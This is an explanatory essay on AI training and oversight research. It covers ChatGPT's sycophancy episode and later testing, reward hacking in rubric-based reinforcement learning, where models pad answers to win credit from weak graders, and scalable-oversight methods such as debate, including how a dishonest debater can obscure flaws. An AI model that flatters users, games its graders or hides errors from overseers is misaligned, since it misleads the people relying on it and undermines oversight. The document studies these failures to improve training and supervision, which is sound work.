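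OpenAI described the restored March version as more balanced, but Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The April update was live for only a few days, so it can't account for most of a pattern that ran through the spring and summer. Case reports can't establish how many of the crises the chatbot caused, but they concern harms that the release tests were poorly designed to find.

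In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, and to act on proxy measurements or qualitative signals even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give spot checks more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In the earlier account, it had promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight in the feedback it collects. OpenAI did not say how strong an expert's objection must be to stop a release, which is the hard part of the decision it got wrong.

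### How OpenAI has tested for sycophancy since

The first published scores came with GPT-5 that August, in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The company graded responses to a fixed set of realistic conversations, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the reasoning version scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, the fast version's responses were sycophantic 69 percent less often than GPT-4o's among free users and 75 percent less often among paying users.

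OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the offline improvement partly reflects that training. The live result is stronger evidence because it comes from real conversations, although it still depends on what OpenAI counts as sycophantic. *GPT-5s Are Alive* accepts that the improvement is large but warns that training against flattery people can recognise may eventually produce flattery they don't notice, in which case the score would keep falling while users were no better off.

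Some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with people, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI later decided to retire GPT-4o. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved* cites people briefed on the decision, who said it was partly because the company had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. About 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users were still choosing GPT-4o each day.

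By 2026, OpenAI's published tests for its default models had shifted towards the harms that sycophancy can contribute to. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) and *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) list no separate sycophancy test, though the company may run one without publishing it. Both report results for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in long conversations with a simulated user, who reacts to the model's replies and tries to draw out bad ones.

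The measures conflicted again in the August release. In the simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policy fell from 96.7 percent for the previous default model to 90.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop, but live experiments showed no increase in bad responses. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the disparity. This decision was easier to defend than the one in April 2025 because the company designs the simulations to be unusually difficult, and this time the live experiment measured the harm itself, not only whether users were pleased.

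But live experiments can easily miss rare failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports a rate of 3.7 unsafe replies about self-harm per 100,000 for an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. At that rate, a sample of 50,000 replies would contain about two, and even a doubling of the rate would be hard to distinguish from chance.

In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested a way to estimate such rates before release. They took recent conversations with the current model, removed its last reply from each, and had the candidate model write a new one. Another model then graded the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The test cases therefore came from what people actually ask, including requests for personal advice that a test designer might not think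 of. The method correctly predicted whether disallowed content would become more or less frequent in 12 of the 13 cases where the real frequency of a given kind changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual sets of difficult prompts did so in 7. The method's typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5.

The 20 categories do not include sycophancy as such. The closest are emotional reliance, which means encouraging a harmful dependence on the chatbot, and reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. For GPT-5.4, the method underestimated both. It forecast 10.6 replies per 100,000 that encouraged emotional reliance (the real figure was 32.1) and 3.1 that reinforced such beliefs (the real figure was 5.2). In both cases, assuming that the new model would behave like the old one would have given a slightly better estimate.

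## Rubric graders that reward what an answer contains

Developers can try to avoid gaps like the one in OpenAI's launch tests by writing a *rubric* for each question, which is a weighted list of criteria for a good answer. A grader, usually another language model, marks each criterion as met or not met. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe how the weighted total then serves as the reward in training. The method suits medical advice or explanations of science, where no test suite can settle whether an answer is good. Developers can also inspect a rubric score more easily than a reward model's single score, because they can see which criteria earned the reward.

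Hiring experts to write a list of criteria for every training question costs too much. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), OpenAI models used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each question and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

### From a list of criteria to a reward

The usual calculation is

reward = total weight of the criteria the answer meets / total weight of all criteria.

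If a criterion describes something undesirable, the answer earns that criterion's weight by avoiding it. Suppose a patient asks why her haemoglobin fell during pregnancy, and the grader has four criteria with the illustrative weights below.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass, which dilutes the blood | 9 | Met | Met |
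| Lists at least three symptoms of anaemia | 6 | Not met | Met |
| Advises the patient to consult a healthcare provider | 3 | Met | Met |
| Contains no medically incorrect statements | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Reward | | 14/20 = 0.70 | 18/20 = 0.90 |

The long answer scores higher despite containing a false statement. It would still score 0.90 with five false statements, because it can fail the last criterion only once.

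The first three are *presence-based criteria*, which an answer satisfies by containing something, whatever else it contains. The fourth is absence-based, because an answer satisfies it by not containing something bad. Training on such a reward can go wrong because the grader marks a criterion as met when it isn't, or, even if the grader makes no mistakes, because the rubric gives too little weight to what matters.

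### Training against a weak and a strong grader

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two failures in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training moved it towards those that scored above the group's average. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection written by language models.

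In each subject, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers compared both graders with a panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which applied the same rubrics but never supplied the reward. On the untrained model's answers, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9 percent of medical criteria and 75.8 percent of science criteria. The strong grader agreed on 92.1 percent in both subjects, but it costs much more to run, which is partly why developers still use weak graders.

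Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at 300 test questions per subject and picked out the newly credited criteria, those that the grader now marked as met but had not marked as met at the previous check. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

Under the weak grader, the rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. Late in training, then, most of the model's apparent new progress was recognised by no panel member. Under the strong grader, the rate stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. In medicine, the rate under the weak grader rose similarly for versions of the model with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem was not limited to a small model.

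The rate could have climbed partly because real improvement slowed. If 30 new credits are real and 20 are grader mistakes, the rate is 40 percent. If real credits later fall to 10 while mistakes stay at 20, the rate rises to 67 percent, although the model exploits the grader no more than before. But the answers also got worse. The panel's score for the weakly graded medical model peaked around the middle of training and then slipped. The model's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, followed the same pattern, falling from 0.293 at step 200 to 0.277 at step 450. The strongly graded model finished at 0.316, close to its peak.

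The figures for the strong grader are harder to interpret because some of the 15 to 28 percent may be the panel's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with about 3,200 verdicts from human experts in each subject, using a score that counts met and unmet criteria equally. In medicine, the panel's unanimous verdict scored 80.5, the strong grader 80.2 and the weak one 76.3, so by that standard the strong grader is about as good as the panel that checked it.

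### Credit for content that is missing

Across the four runs, the researchers collected 53,447 cases in which the grader gave credit and the whole panel refused it. GPT-5.4 described what the grader had failed to enforce in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types.

| Type of mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion requires at least three items, each explained, and the answer only names several |
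| Credit for unstated content | 34.6% | The answer makes a recommendation but omits the required reason for it |
| Credit for the right topic in place of the precise claim | 29.4% | The criterion requires the statement about plasma and red cells, and the answer says only that blood changes in pregnancy |

(The last example is an illustration based on one of the study's criteria.) The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same and hardly changed during training. The graders already had instructions to reject a criterion if any part of it was unmet, so repeating that more firmly would probably not help much.

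In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) directly tested whether credit depends on the required content. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marks the criterion as met.

The test used 1,000 answers. GPT-5.5 made two edited copies of each, removing everything needed to meet a particular criterion from one and only general remarks from the other. Of the criteria it had credited in the original answers, GPT-4o-mini as grader still credited 82.0 percent without the required content and 93.1 percent without the general remarks. For GPT-5.4-mini, a newer model, the figures were 69.8 and 95.0 percent.

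Dividing the second figure by the first gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.4 for GPT-5.4-mini, so a pass on these criteria is weak evidence that the content is there. The ratios cover only criteria that the grader had already credited, and would probably be higher across all criteria. Even so, they are about as poor as the ratios for the human raters who approved programs after running a few simple tests.

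### When the grader is right and the rubric is incomplete

To study the second failure, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained under the strong grader with the original model's answers on 500 questions. The three panel models judged each pair once with the rubric and once without it. Both kinds of judging produced a majority winner on 432 questions. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 373 of these (86 percent). Without it, they preferred the original model on 355 (82 percent). The paper's text gives 85.8 and 78.4 percent, which do not match its tally, but the preference reverses under either set of figures.

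The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The strong grader reduced the drop in overall quality but did not eliminate it. In medicine, quality fell by 2.26 points under the weak grader and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points under the weak grader and 0.31 under the strong one.

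The researchers attribute this result to the rubrics' criteria. They had a model classify all 12,956 criteria for the 500 questions and found that 90.2 percent of the weight went to criteria that check whether an answer contains something, 8.6 percent to criteria that check whether it leaves something out, and the rest to criteria that fit neither group.

| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met by original model | Met by trained model |
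|---|---|---|---|
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| A style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| No incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| No other undesirable content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

Disclaimers improved most, by nearly 35 points. They are about the easiest thing to add, because one sentence about seeing a doctor fits almost any medical answer. Specific statements accounted for half the weight but improved by only 12.5 points. It is easy to list facts an answer should contain, but nobody can list every way it might be false, misleading or padded.

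The trained model's answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more claims and more false claims, but not a higher share of false claims. Factual correctness ratings fell, but the judges' instructions based them on the *number* of false claims (7 for none, 5 for one or two, and 1 for five or more), so an answer three times as long with the same error rate scores lower. The judges were also told to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The "rubric-free" judges were therefore using a short rubric that favoured brevity. Patients may well share that preference, since each false medical claim can do harm, but the lower ratings don't show that a larger share of the model's claims became false.

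The evidence against presence-based criteria is also correlational, because the researchers did not train one model on a balanced rubric and another on an unbalanced one. They found a smaller decline on HealthBench, where presence-based criteria make up 76.1 percent of the weight, and call this consistent with their explanation. But their model never trained on HealthBench's rubrics, so the balance of those rubrics can't explain why judges who didn't see the rubrics found a smaller decline.

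### The weighted sum as an alternative explanation

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the criteria, which lets an answer that misses the most important point recover the lost reward by satisfying several easy ones. After Qwen3-4B was trained on medical rubrics, its coverage of HealthBench's question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which measured whether the answer got the main decision right for that patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician-written criteria for the case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text.

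A test before training had already shown the incentive. Naming one more checklist item in the untrained model's answers, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points.

The researchers then grouped the same criteria without rewording them. An answer earned a group's weight only if it met every criterion in the group. In the pregnancy example, one group might combine the explanation of dilution with the ban on incorrect statements, for a joint weight of 11. The long answer would then earn 9/20, or 0.45, and the short one would keep its 0.70. In the experiment, grouping raised the score for appropriate decisions from 26.0 to 34.9. Making the answers 42 percent shorter raised it only to 27.1, so length alone was not the cause. The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as one description and adds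 a condition that voids the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. This method scored 36.8, far below the untrained model's 54.1.

This result limits the first explanation but does not replace it. The way criteria combine clearly matters in medicine, but most of the loss remained after the change. In science, simple grouping recovered little. The science judges also disagreed widely without a rubric, with one preferring the untrained model in 1.2 percent of pairs and another in 90.3 percent.

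### Dropping criteria at random

If the same criteria earn reward at every training step, a model can eventually learn a shortcut for satisfying each one. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly remove some of each rubric's criteria at every step. The grader scores all answers to the same question with the same shortened rubric, so their scores remain comparable. Evaluation uses the full rubric. The change takes one line of code and no extra calls to the grader.

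They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, score answers to separate benchmark questions. The table gives averages for the 8-billion-parameter model late in training.

| Subject | Criteria dropped | Stronger judge's score | Criteria wrongly credited by the grader | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 31.2% |
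| Medicine | About half | 30.1% | 37.2% | 31.5% |
| Science | None | 50.4% | 37.3% | 67.5% |
| Science | About half | 57.4% | 29.5% | 69.8% |

"Wrongly credited" means the stronger judge disagreed. The gain in science is substantial. The medical gains are less certain, because almost every setting had only one training run. The largest medical gain, 3 points, came from the 4-billion-parameter model, which scored 26.2 percent with dropout and 23.2 without. When Yang and colleagues repeated that dropout run, the model scored 23.1, so the gain disappeared.

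Dropping criteria slowed the late decline but did not prevent it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 without. Stopping the ordinary run near its peak would have preserved more quality than dropout did, if the developer could tell when the score had peaked. The developer can't tell this from the training reward, because it keeps rising.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a signal that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric into the model's instructions, had it write ten answers to each question, and measured how likely the same model would be to write those answers without the rubric. In all four runs this likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. The same test showed how much of the task consists of guessing the rubric's criteria. The untrained medical model's panel score was 0.75 when it was shown the criteria and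 0.25 when it wasn't. Without the criteria, training under the weak grader never raised the score above 0.38.

Many rubrics also contain redundant criteria, which weakens dropout. One medical rubric has 16 criteria for a question about the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a common dislocation. Several restate the same age range, and one requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50 percent chance of removal, all three are removed only one time in eight. Block Dropout therefore groups similar criteria and removes whole groups. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six comparisons that the paper reports, but in the one setting where each method was run twice, ordinary dropout did better in the other pair of runs.

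Neither version adds anything that the rubric lacks. If presence-based criteria carry 90 percent of the weight in the full list, they will, on average, carry 90 percent in a random half of it.

### Attacking the rubric and adapting it

RubricArmor looks for criteria missing from a rubric before training starts. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric for "What is the capital of France?" that checks only for the name of the city. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks.

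Their system has one model write an answer that satisfies every criterion in the rubric but contains a serious flaw. A separate judge confirms the flaw, and a repair model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the flawed answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewing model finds that the other criteria still work. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote in one go scored the better answer higher in 70.1 percent of pairs, and the repaired rubrics did so in 77.1 percent. Most of this gain depended on the attacker writing out an actual flawed answer, since accuracy reached only 71.7 percent when it just described possible flaws. The repaired rubrics were barely longer than the originals, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than additional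 ones.

Models trained on these rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating rubrics, including every comparison that controlled for length or style. This is indirect evidence that the models exploited their rubrics less, since nobody measured wrongly credited criteria or false claims during training. The repairs also depend on a judge to confirm each flaw, and the judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric.

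MetaRubric instead changes the reward as the model learns. For each criterion, the grader scores separately whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. The criterion earns only the lowest of the three scores. After each stage of training, the system gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the model most often fails. It may also reword an ambiguous criterion, for example from "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location", if this brings the grader closer to a reference panel.

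Fan and Yoon tested MetaRubric partly on PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research abstracts with fixed answers, so the result does not depend on a model's grading. Accuracy was 6.0 to 20.4 points higher than with ordinary training on an unchanging rubric. But MetaRubric beat the best of three other training algorithms by only 0.2 to 1.8 points, and each figure comes from one run. Removing the evidence checks lowered scores by 1.2 points on a hard HealthBench subset and 2.6 on a dental benchmark. Retraining a 4-billion-parameter model from the start on the finished rubric recovered only 5 percent of the gain on HealthBench, so better wording alone explains little of the method's success.

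### Penalising false and needless sentences

The most obvious repair is to add the missing criteria. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tried this with the same base model and medical rubrics that Mahmoud's team used. They added two general criteria, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and one requiring every claim to be correct. In another run they gave more weight to the absence-based criteria already in the rubrics. Neither change helped much. A probable reason, as in the pregnancy example, is that once a long answer fails "every claim is correct", further false claims don't lower its score.

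Their own reward, called FORK, checks every sentence. *Precision* is the share of sentences that are both necessary and factually correct, and *coverage* is the ordinary rubric score. In its simplest form,

reward = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage).

The result is low if either part is low, so a model can't make up for false sentences by covering more topics. In the table, a win means that GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

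| Reward used in training | Coverage | Precision | Length in characters | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Ordinary rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| More weight on absence-based criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 9,106 | 8.5% |
| Grader's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% |
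| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

FORK kept most of the gain in coverage and more than doubled precision. Asking the grader which answer was better overall won almost as often but lost about half the gain in coverage. Checking whether claims are true without checking whether they are needed would probably not be enough. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes a training reward that counted supported claims and rose when the model added true but irrelevant ones.

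These win rates depend heavily on how the judge is told to decide. Ryu and colleagues used the same instructions as Mahmoud's team, which favour short, accurate answers, and FORK rewards similar qualities. When they switched to different instructions, FORK's win rate rose from 68.0 to 84.8 percent. A variant that drew up separate precision criteria for each question before training rose from 20.7 to 88.6 percent, overtaking FORK. The same trained models produced the answers both times. Human experts had checked the panel in Mahmoud's study, but only on individual criteria and on answers from older models. They did not judge which of two whole answers a patient would be better off reading, although these win rates depend on that judgment.

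## Judges who check the answers of a more knowledgeable model

The raters in Wen's experiment were short of time. Someone who judges a model's answer about surgery or contract law may also lack knowledge, which is harder to fix. *Scalable oversight* methods are meant to let a weaker judge supervise a more capable AI system. The simplest is to let the judge question the system. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than people or models did alone. They thought strategies such as cross-examining the model had helped.

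### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, re-examined the transcripts. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions about factual knowledge, participants took an average of 4.5 turns in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. They did best when they asked the model nothing. One would expect this pattern if participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

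A judge can outscore a more knowledgeable model without checking any of its answers. Suppose the judge knows the answers to 40 percent of four-option questions and guesses on the rest, scoring 55 percent. The model gets 70 percent right, both on the questions the judge knows and on those the judge doesn't. If the judge copies the model only on the unfamiliar questions, the judge scores 40 + 0.6 × 70, or 82 percent. But the judge approves every answer to those questions, right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio of the approval is 1. The judge's advantage disappears once the model knows everything the judge knows.

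The transcripts don't prove that this is what happened. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, so the pattern doesn't show that questioning a model is harmful. The pattern was also absent from Bowman's other task, where the questions were about stories too long to read in the time allowed. Participants could seldom have known those answers already, so they must have gained something from the model in another way.

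### Twenty minutes of research

Recchia and colleagues then used questions that few participants could answer unaided. In a pilot, 192 people each chatted with a model about four two-option questions. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time, and the people it assisted were right 69 percent of the time. Another group first read the model's arguments for both answers, which the researchers call a one-turn debate. This group scored 73 percent, which was not significantly different from the model alone. In the longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) add that reading both arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, which are the ones that need an overseer. Overall, though, the group did no better than if it had copied the model.

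People had far more time in the main study. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar. For each question they estimated the probability of each answer, saw GPT-4's answer, and revised their estimates. They then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI tools before giving a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time"; it was wrong on 12 of the 48. Half of them also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research.

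Participants with the guiding questions were right 73 percent of the time, and those without them 74 percent. Someone who accepted GPT-4's answers without checking them would have scored 75 percent and saved about 16 hours. Wen's experiment did not show how much raters would benefit from more time, but 20 minutes was evidently not enough for people without the relevant training.

The research also raised participants' confidence in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, though by less. One participant who had accepted a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer". That participant had judged whether the search turned up anything against GPT-4's answer, which is easier than judging whether the answer was correct.

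Finding no contradiction is weak evidence that an answer is right. Suppose a non-expert finds a contradiction for 20 percent of wrong answers and, by misreading something, for 5 percent of right ones. Someone who starts out 75 percent confident in an answer should then go up to 78 percent after finding nothing and down to 43 percent after finding a contradiction. Most searches on wrong answers would find nothing, but average confidence in those answers would still fall to 71 percent. Since the participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose, they probably gave too much weight to finding nothing, or to details that supported only part of an answer. The study included only 12 wrong answers, so the web pages on those topics may also have been unusually misleading by chance.

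Legal, medical and Lojban experts thought that only 39 percent of the guiding questions for the 12 wrong answers would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. In the first wave of 67 participants, those who had the guiding questions did worse than the others on all three measures. In the second wave, the two groups did not differ.

These null results are weak evidence about scalable oversight in general. Recchia and colleagues tested two simple methods on two-option questions, with non-expert judges and models from 2023, and did not test debates with several rounds. They can rule out a large benefit from this kind of guidance, since the averages and spread of the two groups indicate that the gain could be at most about one percentage point. Their results also suggest that judges should do better with any other method than they do by reading the model's answer and its reasons. They knew of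 no published test in which human judges of a frontier model had met that standard.

### Evidence without the verdict

Participants in the main study had seen GPT-4's answer before they looked for evidence. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, varied what people saw when they judged whether single sentences from Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged the same sentences by splitting each one into claims, searching the web, selecting quotations, and reasoning to a verdict. Across 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7 percent of the time and individual people 75.1 percent.

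The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the fact-checker was right 60.5 percent of the time and a majority vote of people was right 71.3 percent of the time, so it made sense to give those sentences to people. The researchers then tested nine ways of showing people the fact-checker's work.

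Only one of the displays significantly improved accuracy on these sentences, and it showed the search results and quotations but no reasoning, verdict or confidence score. When the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, raters with this display were right 79.3 percent of the time, against 71.3 percent for raters with no help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0 percent of the time, against 61.5 percent without help, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did better when the verdict was right (86 percent), but significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Adding the confidence score did not prevent this. A display with two opposing arguments neither helped nor hurt, and Jain and colleagues suspect that raters may have ignored it.

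A likely explanation is that raters can compare a quotation with the sentence, but can do little more than accept or reject a verdict. The quotations may also be sound even when the fact-checker reasons badly from them.

Combining the fact-checker's verdicts on most sentences with ratings from evidence-assisted people on the 280 difficult ones gave 91.3 percent accuracy overall. With unassisted people, accuracy was 89.3 percent, but the researchers had collected those ratings earlier, when the raters had less practice. With unassisted ratings from a later round, it was 90.3 percent. By then the evidence no longer helped raters significantly, and the full display with verdict and confidence made them less accurate than no help did. A company that adopted the best display from the first test would have to keep testing it.

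### The right verdict for the wrong reason

These experiments scored only the judge's verdict, and a judge who rejects a flawed answer may still have missed the flaw. *FindTheFlaws* (2026), also by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, is a collection of long solutions to problems in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban. Experts have marked or described the errors in most of them. In the science set the errors are deliberate, like those researchers plant to test peer reviewers. A judge gets one score for calling each solution correct or flawed and a separate score for identifying the error the expert identified.

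The extended version, *FindTheFlaws* (2025), gives both scores for several models. In the science set, the experts wrote the flawed solutions to fool non-experts.

| Model acting as judge | Flawed solutions rejected | Error correctly identified | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.8% | 53.4% | 62.3% |
| o3-mini | 95.8% | 61.8% | 44.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.1% | 65.4% | 41.9% |
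| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 41.0% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 68.1% | 31.4% | 45.8% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected almost every flawed solution but identified the error in little more than half of them. It also rejected most of the correct solutions, and was only about 1.5 times as likely to reject a flawed solution as a correct one. Much of its success therefore came from a general tendency to reject solutions.

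The second score is a little harsh because it counts only the first error in a solution, and even o3, given the correct and flawed solutions side by side, agreed with the experts about the first error only 78.5 percent of the time. These models are also old, and the best result from a later group that included o3 and Claude Opus 4 was 69.1 percent.

Evidently, judges also find it harder to identify problems in an argument when its conclusion is correct. For the programming set, GPT-4 wrote arguments for and against each program. Experts found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the right verdict. When another judge had to identify such a problem, the best model succeeded 40.1 percent of the time and human experts 26.4 percent. For arguments that reached the wrong verdict, the figures were 76.8 and 59.6 percent. Experts often disagreed about what the problem was, which lowers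 all these scores.

If the consequential claim is only "this program is wrong", a judge who rejects the program by luck does no harm. But researchers usually want to know whether the judge would catch errors in other, harder work, and a correct verdict is poor evidence of that unless the judge can also point to the error.

### Turning a large claim into a small one

Several methods are meant to give the judge something small enough to check properly. In *critique*, a model points out specific flaws and the judge decides whether they are real. The extended *FindTheFlaws* paper describes an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2022) in which model-written critiques helped people find about 50 percent more flaws in summaries. A confirmed flaw shows that something is wrong, but a report of no flaws is reassuring only if the critic would have found and reported any that existed.

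*Debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, gives the critic an incentive to look for errors. Two models take opposite sides, and training rewards whichever convinces the judge. In the recursive form, the debaters break the disputed claim into smaller ones until the judge can settle one directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work for a large change to a program. The reviewing model claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input, and the coding model traces the function step by step. The reviewer disputes a step that calls a library, the coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. A person can then check the version without reading the rest of the code.

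The version number by itself is almost no evidence of whether the whole change works. It can settle the debate only because of how the debaters arrived at it. If a claim is false, at least one of the smaller claims supporting it must also be false. A coder who supports "this works on every valid input" with "it works on these five" breaks that rule, because all five smaller claims can be true even if the main one is false. The opponent must also be able to find the false part and have a reason to attack it. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who picks a step at random has a 0.1 percent chance of finding it, but an opponent who knows where it is can challenge it directly.

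The judge also has to get the small question right, which is less certain than it sounds. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2020) in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their decisions on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

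In some tests of debate, judges were more accurate when they heard two sides than when they heard one adviser whom the researchers had told to defend the wrong answer half the time. But such an adviser is wrong far more often than most current models, so debate had an easier standard to beat than the one Recchia and colleagues suggest.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

In 2020, Barnes and colleagues described a more basic weakness of recursive debate that they had found in experiments, the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so hard that the opponent cannot find the false one, even when both debaters know that one is false.

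Suppose the dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime. The number is not prime, and quick tests can show this without revealing any of its factors. The debater splits the claim into ten: there is no factor in the first range of numbers, none in the second, and so on. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but it can't find out which without factoring the number, which neither debater can do. If only one range contains a factor, an opponent who attacks a range at random picks a true claim nine times in ten and loses. The judge can't just believe an opponent who insists that there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument.

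An earlier protocol avoided the problem by making the debater write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to judge any part of it. For a large program, the debater would have to document how and why every piece works, which would remove most of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change what the opponent does. In prover-estimator debate, one model (the prover) breaks the claim into parts, and the other (the estimator) gives each part a probability of being true. The prover must then argue that one of these probabilities is too high or too low. In the example, the estimator could give each range a 90 percent chance of containing no factor. A prover that doesn't know where the factors are can't show that any of the ten probabilities is wrong, so it loses. The researchers prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest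 prover with roughly comparable computing effort.

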